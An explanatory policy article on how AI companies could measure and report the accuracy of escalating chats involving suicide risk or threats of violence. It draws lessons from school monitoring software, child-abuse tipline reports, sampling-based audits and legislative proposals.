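Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. The companies that sell it don't disclose their false-alarm rates, but public schools must answer records requests. Lurye (2025) used such a request to obtain data from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

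Precision was therefore a little over a third, if every alert that wasn't a nonissue counts as correct. It was much lower if only imminent threats count. School officials say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If it detected 50 in those ten months, about 4% of the alerts concerned imminent danger.

The alerts were also a burden on staff. Soon after the software arrived, the district's superintendent said that staff were overwhelmed and had not had enough training, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms, one of which had sent students from a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the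 district, facing a lawsuit from students, then replaced Gaggle with a similar product. Any later change in the number of alerts could come from the new software.

#### What counts as an alert

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle raised alerts about almost 2,200 students within a year, roughly a tenth of enrollment, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students, but its school safety program received fewer than 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Relative to enrollment, Vancouver's yearly figure is about 80 times as high. The difference in alerts may be even larger, because Vancouver's figure counts students, some of whom may have had several alerts.

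The 80-fold gap between Washington and Florida probably arose because the Polk County program received only the more serious alerts, after someone else had dismissed the rest. Teenagers in the two states surely don't differ that much in how troubled they are. An AI company could produce a similar gap by counting flags in one report and reviewed cases in the next.

Staff and students can also disagree about whether an alert helped. A counselor in Vancouver said even a false alarm lets her meet a student she may not know. A student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene, and thought this was "a bit much." The counselor might record an alert like this as helpful even if the student considered it a mistake.

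#### What happened to the students

The Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows the authorities to order a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. The total isn't enough to tell how many of the 72 needed to be in a hospital, though a software company might present it as proof that its alerts were serious.

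One of the worst mistakes in Lurye's account could look like a success in an outcome table. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

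This alert would count as correct if precision were measured by arrests or court orders. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment." But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring people to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, so the school had little discretion to do that.

Keeping detailed records of alerts is also risky. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for information, the schools accidentally gave them almost 3,500 unredacted student documents with no password protection, according to The Seattle Times and the Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. An AI company that tracked what happened to its users would hold similar files on adults too.

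Schools have a great advantage over AI companies in judging alerts because they know the student and can talk to them the next morning. OpenAI may know little more about a user than an email address and what they typed.

### Child abuse reports to the CyberTipline

The CyberTipline is by far the largest of these systems. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs it. US companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the tipline, and NCMEC passes the reports to police around the world.

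NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports. NCMEC made more than 18.8 million "referrals," which usually contain enough information for the police to act. It classed more than 4.5 million reports as "informational," because they contained too little information or an image that many people had already reported. These add up to more than 21.3 million. NCMEC doesn't explain why, but it may have counted some reports more than once if they went to several countries.

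NCMEC considered only 49% of 2022 reports actionable, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). Based on the 2025 figures, the share would be at least 80%. The higher share doesn't show that outcomes improved, because a report can contain enough information to investigate and still produce no result.

Estimates of how many reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's tipline lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5% to 7.6%. The lower estimate comes from testimony to Congress, and the higher one from an interview with a single officer. Better data were hard to find even though the tipline had been running for more than 25 years when Grossman and colleagues published their study, because the law doesn't require the police to tell the center what happened. An AI company that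 wants to know what its referrals led to will probably have to arrange to be told the outcome when it makes them.

Reports can have useful results besides arrests. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in his state led to the rescue of a child, or to help for a child who was being blackmailed over sexual images.

#### Reports that look the same

Part of the difficulty is that police can't tell which reports matter without investigating them. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, imagine a detective with two reports, each about a person who posted a single, decades-old image. Such reports rarely lead to anything further, but occasionally the person who posted the image is abusing a child. Police who receive two angry chat transcripts from an AI company could face the same problem.

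The detective also loses time on memes that are technically illegal but that people shared as a bad joke. Companies can mark these on the reporting form, but many don't.

#### A million false alarms

In an extreme case, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports in 2025 without having people check them first. The reports were about images and videos from the public web that Amazon had scanned and removed before training its AI models. After people reviewed the reports, Amazon concluded that 99.6% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 cases and retracted the rest.

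Before the retraction, these false alarms made up about 5% of all reports to the tipline in 2025 and most of the reports connected with generative AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, had wondered what Amazon's reports meant ever since a newspaper published the number for early 2025. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she explains that companies tick the form's "Generative AI" box for different reasons. Readers could easily have taken the total as evidence of a sharp rise in AI-generated abuse. OpenAI has people review cases before it contacts the police, which should prevent mistakes on this scale.

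#### When recipients answer back

Some companies hear about their mistakes from the people who receive their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarizes NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and considered over 80% of those unusable. Officers may comment more often on bad reports than on good ones, so the 80% may not apply to all of Snapchat's 752,000 reports that year.

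Snap (2026), the company behind Snapchat, replied that NCMEC had ignored its progress. After the two discussed the problem in 2024, Snap cut its reports of online enticement by more than half, partly by moving some to other categories, and made the remaining reports more detailed. A drop in the number of reports can therefore reflect better reporting.

NCMEC also found that Meta had failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal ideation. Meta has since updated its training and its procedures for such reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Police and helplines that hear from AI companies could look for similar failures to escalate, at least in the cases that reach them. X.AI, which develops the chatbot Grok, resubmitted its past reports with more information after NCMEC complained that more than 90% of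 them were unusable by police.

#### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the tipline in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The increase could come from more users, more abuse, better detection or more false alarms. OpenAI also publishes how many pieces of content it reported, but not how many reports the police could use or how many led to an arrest.

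xAI (2026) told the Senate that it had already sent more than 127,000 reports that year, about as many as OpenAI sent in six months. The similar totals don't show which company's reports were more accurate.

NCMEC's list of weak reporters names 12 companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and failed to include adequate location information in more than half of them. The list includes Character.AI's developer and Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools. OpenAI is not on it, which suggests that at least half of its reports could reach the right police force.

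Child abuse reports are easier to check than crisis alerts in one respect. A trained person can often tell from an image whether it is illegal, and software can match it against millions of known images. No equivalent collection of suicidal messages exists, and two people can reasonably disagree about whether a chat shows intent.

American law also limits how far the government can improve the reports. A federal appeals court has ruled that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. If NCMEC told companies what to search for, a court might treat their searches as warrantless government searches and throw out the evidence. NCMEC is therefore reluctant even to put its advice on good reporting in writing. If a US law required AI companies to scan chats for violent plans, courts could throw out evidence for the same reason, making it harder to convict people who planned violence.

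## What a report would need to show escalation accuracy

Researchers learned how often crisis lines missed an emergency by listening to calls, including those where the counselor hadn't sent help. An AI company could check its escalations in a similar way, by having people read some of the chats it escalated and some it didn't. OpenAI has not published such a check.

### The four cells

Every chat falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the company escalated it and whether anyone was in real danger.

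| | Real danger | No real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | Right | Wrong |
| Not escalated | Missed | Rightly left alone |

None of the main published or planned figures fills a single cell.

| Figure | Cells it informs |
|---|---|
| Police referrals, such as OpenAI's 200 | The sum of "right" and "wrong" |
| Prevalence, such as OpenAI's 0.15% | Roughly the sum of "right" and "missed," after correction for the software's errors |
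| Crisis referrals, which California will require | None, because showing someone a helpline is not an escalation |

OpenAI's two figures don't even belong in the same table, since the police referrals concern threats to other people and the 0.15% concerns suicide.

Suppose a company did have matching totals. It scans 100 million chats, escalates 50,000, and somehow knows that 110,000 involve real danger. Those totals would be the same whether all 50,000 escalations were right or all were wrong, so the company also needs the share that were right. If that share is 90%, then 45,000 escalations were right, 5,000 were wrong, and the company missed the other 65,000 chats that involved real danger.

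The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is unsuitable when real cases are rare. The company in our example would be 99.93% accurate, but a company that never escalated anything would still be 99.89% accurate. Wei and colleagues recommend precision and recall instead, and note that anyone who has all four cells can calculate every other measure. They also warn that vague wording lets companies report whichever measure makes them look best.

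### Filling the cells with an audit

The company would have to estimate the 110,000 and the 90% by sampling. Suppose its software flags 150,000 of the 100 million chats. Auditors read a random 1,000 of the flagged chats and judge that 600 involve real danger. The software's precision is therefore about 60%, so about 90,000 of the flagged chats involve real danger.

The auditors then read a random 100,000 of the 99.85 million chats that the software didn't flag. They find 20 real cases, or one in 5,000, which implies that the software missed about 20,000. Its recall is 90,000 out of 110,000, or about 82%.

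Twenty is a small number, so another random sample could easily have contained 14 or 27. Allowing for chance in this sample alone, the software missed about 12,000 to 31,000 cases, and its recall is roughly 74–88%. The range for precision is narrower, at 57–63%.

So far the audit has tested only the software. To test the escalations, the auditors also need to know what the company's own reviewers did with the 1,000 flagged chats. Suppose the reviewers escalated 333 and dismissed 667, and the auditors found 300 real cases in each group. Scaled up, the results look like this:

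| | Real danger | No real danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged but dismissed | 45,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Never flagged | 20,000 | 99,830,000 | 99,850,000 |
| Total | 110,000 | 99,890,000 | 100,000,000 |

The software catches 82% of real cases and 90% of escalations are correct, but only 41% of real cases lead to an escalation. Most of the misses come from the company's reviewers rather than its software, which readers could not have learned from the total of 50,000 escalations.

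### Reading more chats near the threshold

Reading 100,000 chats to find 20 real cases takes a long time. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows mathematically why plain random sampling becomes impractical for estimating recall when real cases are rare. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that auditors can estimate recall much more efficiently by grouping chats by the software's scores and sampling some groups more heavily.

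Suppose 850,000 of the unflagged chats scored just below the threshold for a flag. The auditors read 10,000 of these and find 200 real cases. They read another 90,000 from the other 99 million and find three. Because they read one in 85 of the chats near the threshold, each real case there represents 85. Each of the other three represents 1,100. The estimated number of missed cases is

200 × 85 + 3 × 1,100 = 20,300

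Recall is again about 82%, but the range is about half as wide as before, at roughly 77–84%, even though the auditors read the same number of chats. The auditors need the weights because without them, they would estimate from 203 real cases in 100,000 chats that the software had missed about 200,000 people.

Auditors would need to read some low-scoring chats as well as those near the threshold, because someone who refers to suicide in a private code may get a score close to zero.

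Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. The company samples posts more heavily if they have many views or high risk scores, but gives every post some chance of selection (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). It keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so a company may measure a problem without publishing the result.

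Pinterest uses language models to label the posts, which cut its costs by more than 90%. This would work for an audit of crisis chats only if people checked the models' findings. A model that wrongly marked one harmless chat in 1,000 would add about 100 false cases to the 20 real ones in our random sample.

Stamatis and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with the mental health chatbot Ash. Besides their 600 random sessions, they followed up 318 that had scored just below the threshold they later adopted. Among these 318, they confirmed no cases of at-risk users failing to receive crisis resources. But the random sample contained only six real cases, so the automated judge's true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

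### When the auditors disagree

A larger sample, such as a million chats, would narrow the range around the recall estimate but wouldn't correct the auditors' errors of judgment. Suppose the auditors mistake one harmless chat in 10,000 for a real case. About ten of the 20 cases in the random sample would then be mistakes. The software would have missed only 10,000 people, and its recall would be 90% instead of the estimated 82%.

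Experts may also disagree for reasons that more training can't fix. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies using the same instructions. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually consider 0.40 the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, and interviews suggested that they had different ideas of good care. For example, one put safety first, while another gave more weight to keeping the person engaged.

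It is probably easier to agree on whether a user mentioned suicide than on how to rate a reply, which was the psychiatrists' task. In the Ash study, clinicians agreed on 97% of the sessions they reviewed for suicidal thoughts or self-injury and for crisis resources. Deciding whether a company should have called a user's mother seems more like rating replies.

Jafari and colleagues advise against averaging away such disagreements. An audit could therefore publish two precision figures. If all three auditors consider 450 of the 1,000 flagged chats real, and at least one auditor considers 750 real, precision is between 45% and 75%, depending on how many auditors must agree.

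### What happened afterward

Even if the auditors agreed on every chat, they would know only what the chats appeared to show. To learn whether the person was in danger and whether the escalation helped, somebody has to find out what happened next. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, universities and advocacy groups, lists "evaluating outcomes that actually matter" as an industry-wide challenge in *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*.

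The easiest step is to ask the people who received the escalations. Police could choose from a few standard answers, such as "person not found," "no danger found," "help given" and "arrest." Parents and trusted contacts could answer similar questions. The company would also have to report how many people never replied. Suppose it asks about 1,000 alerts and gets replies about 400, and in 320 of those the recipient says the danger was real. The share of all alerts that involved real danger could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, depending on the 600 with no reply, yet the company could advertise a success rate of 80%.

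For crisis referrals, a company could count how many users reached a counselor. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for Partnership on AI, cites research finding that "warm handoffs," in which a provider connects a patient directly to further care, worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. Counting completed handoffs would reveal more than counting helpline notices, and the company wouldn't have to wait months for the results.

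#### Health and death records

Matching users to health or death records would avoid relying on anyone's answers. A hospital knows its patients' names and dates of birth, but an AI company may have only a user's email address, so many users would go unmatched. To protect users' privacy, an independent body could do the matching and return only totals.

Few people at high risk die by suicide, so deaths would still be a poor test of individual alerts. Records are more useful for finding missed cases, because researchers can start with the harm and work backward. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS, Virginia's legislative commission on technology, suggests that the state collect data from local mental health services on crises associated with digital harms. If those services also asked patients what they had told a chatbot, researchers could use the answers to estimate recall. For example, if 200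 people treated after a suicide attempt had told the same chatbot about their plans, and its maker had escalated 30 of those cases, the company would have missed 85% of them. The estimate would leave out people who died, though families could agree to let researchers examine their relatives' chats.

#### Whether the alert made the difference

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an alert. If a woman is alive a month after OpenAI alerted her sister, that doesn't show whether she would have died had her sister heard nothing. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, in which 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. Their accounts deserve attention and may be right, but even they can't know for certain what they would have done otherwise.

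The number of people who come to no harm after an alert does not show how many the alerts protected. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people are unharmed three months after an alert. If 930 would have been unharmed anyway, the alerts protected a net 20 people, but if 960 would have been, the alerts led to a net 10 more people being harmed. Many people improve without an alert, because software flags them at their worst moment and a suicidal crisis can pass quickly. Alerts can also look harmful when they work, because a company escalates the most dangerous cases. More people may die in the escalated group than in the dismissed group even if the alerts saved some people in the escalated group.

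Measuring the effect of an alert requires comparing people who had one with similar people who didn't. A company can't ethically withhold alerts at random from people in obvious danger. But it could compare people who scored just above the threshold for human review with people who scored just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. These comparisons need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in suicide attempts from 5% to 4%, a simple comparison would need about 6,700 people in each group. To detect the same proportional fall in deaths, from 0.3% to 0.24%, it would need about 117,000 in each.

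### Objections to publishing more

The most serious objection is that the audit itself intrudes on users' privacy. In our random sample of unflagged chats, people would read 99,980 private conversations from users who were in no danger. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, notes that an algorithm's conclusions about a user's mental state can count as protected health data in some states. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, since the details of their lives may identify them, and removing those details can destroy the context an auditor needs. A company could reduce the intrusion by having a model read most of the chats and showing people only the doubtful ones, plus a small random sample as a check. It could also ask users for permission, as the Ash team did, although the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

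Publishing the totals is much less risky, but if OpenAI reported that two of its four referrals in a small country were mistaken, neighbors who saw the police arrive might guess who the figures described. The company could reduce this risk by combining countries or half-years until each published number was at least ten.

Some users, especially those planning violence, might use a list of phrases the software misses to avoid detection. The company should therefore show that list to auditors but keep it out of the public report. It can still publish recall, because knowing that recall is 82% doesn't help anyone phrase a threat.

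Hanson also notes that chatbots recognize explicit statements about suicide much better than passive ones. In one test, a chatbot treated a remark about wondering about death lately as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Hanson concludes that companies will struggle to produce accurate transparency reports. A company's count of the notices it sent can still be accurate, but it doesn't show readers how many people needed one. To find that out, the company would need to sample the chats it didn't flag.

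Lawyers will worry, with some reason, that a company's own estimate that it missed 20,000 people in danger would help plaintiffs sue it. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that greater liability discourages investment in better detection, and Techdirt makes a similar argument. Hanson wants policymakers to clarify safe harbors, which protect companies that meet certain conditions. A law could bar plaintiffs from using audit totals as proof of negligence but still let them use the records of their own case. Only companies that carry out the audit should get this protection, because otherwise it would also reward companies that never look for their mistakes.

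Cost is a weak reason for OpenAI not to run these audits. At two minutes per chat, 20 people could read all 101,000 chats in our first audit in about a month. A startup couldn't do that. SB 796, one of two chatbot bills that JCOTS studied, would have covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. But size alone is a poor cutoff, because a small companion app may attract many people in crisis. A higher rate of crisis chats also makes an audit cheaper, because reviewers can read fewer chats to find each case. The Ash study found six cases in 600 sessions. Small companies that use the same detection software could also pool their samples.

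Companies could also game any published score. A company judged on only one measure could raise its recall by escalating everyone or its precision by escalating only the most blatant cases. Publishing both makes this harder, but a company could still manipulate the definition of real danger. In our example, suppose 10,000 of the 90,000 cases the software caught and 15,000 of the 20,000 it missed involved only indirect hints. If the company stopped counting hints, its recall would rise from 82% to 94% without any improvement in its software. An outside auditor would need the power to reject such a change, or at least to publish the result under both definitions.

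### What others have proposed

Partnership on AI prepared the primer for a March 2026 workshop for more than 50 people, including staff from AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal crises. It published a lightly revised version of the primer in May. The primer includes questions about how to measure effectiveness and how to report results while protecting users' privacy, but it doesn't list what companies should publish.

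Workshop participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics, and they wanted shared tests. They also discussed a trusted third party that could hold sensitive chats and make them available to researchers. If researchers could also sample the unflagged chats, they could fill all four cells, but the third party would be another place from which the chats could leak. A safer arrangement might let researchers analyze chats on the company's own servers and take away only totals.

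Georgetown Law's proposals rely more on government. They include independent audits, which public agencies would ideally conduct or at least review. They also include public logs of incidents, response times and summaries of complaints. Each company would also report how many researchers it has turned away, and why. An incident log would reveal only the missed cases that somebody noticed.

Of the two Virginia bills, HB 635 would have required quarterly public figures on matters such as how often a chatbot redirected users to mental health services. SB 796 would have required a company to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency it knew to be linked to its chatbot. The quarterly figures would have had the same weaknesses as California's count, while the incident reports could have exposed individual failures. JCOTS recommends collecting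 data on both crisis referrals and inappropriate responses to crises, then reviewing after a year whether anyone has learned from the data. California's law includes no such review.

Ryan McBain, who led the study of public ChatGPT conversations described earlier, suggested in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* that companies publish their scores on tests designed with clinicians and covering very low to very high risk. These scores would make chatbots easier to compare but can't fill the four cells, because the tests don't involve real users. He also wants independent testing and monitoring after release, which could fill them.

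AI companies could model the format of their reports on the European Commission's standard template for content moderation reports. The Commission says it introduced the template because inconsistent reports had made it hard to compare how services moderate content. According to a Commission notice, the template is machine-readable, so researchers don't have to copy numbers out of differently formatted reports.

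A legislature would have to decide who draws the sample, whichever model it chose. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argues that a company's internal validation can't substitute for independent oversight. An auditor who reads only the chats a company hands over isn't very independent. The auditor should pick chats at random from a complete log. SB 243's abandoned audit requirement could have specified this. Governments may need to hire people for this work, since JCOTS reports that Virginia has no designated agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

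### The minimum figures

A report could answer the main questions about escalation accuracy with eight entries, given separately for suicide risk and for threats to others.

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Users and chats covered, with dates and countries | How large is the group behind the other figures? |
| Flags, human reviews and escalations, by recipient | What did the company do? |
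| Precision of escalations, from a random sample | How often was an escalation right? |
| Estimated real cases not escalated, with a range, split into software misses and reviewer dismissals | How often did the company miss someone, and at which step? |
| Agreement among independent auditors, with strict and lenient precision | How much do the results depend on who judged them? |
| Median time from first flag to escalation, and the time for the slowest tenth | Did the warning arrive while it could still help? |
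| Outcomes after a week and after three months, including unknown outcomes | What happened to the people concerned? |
| Dates of changes to definitions, thresholds and software | Can readers compare this report with the last one? |
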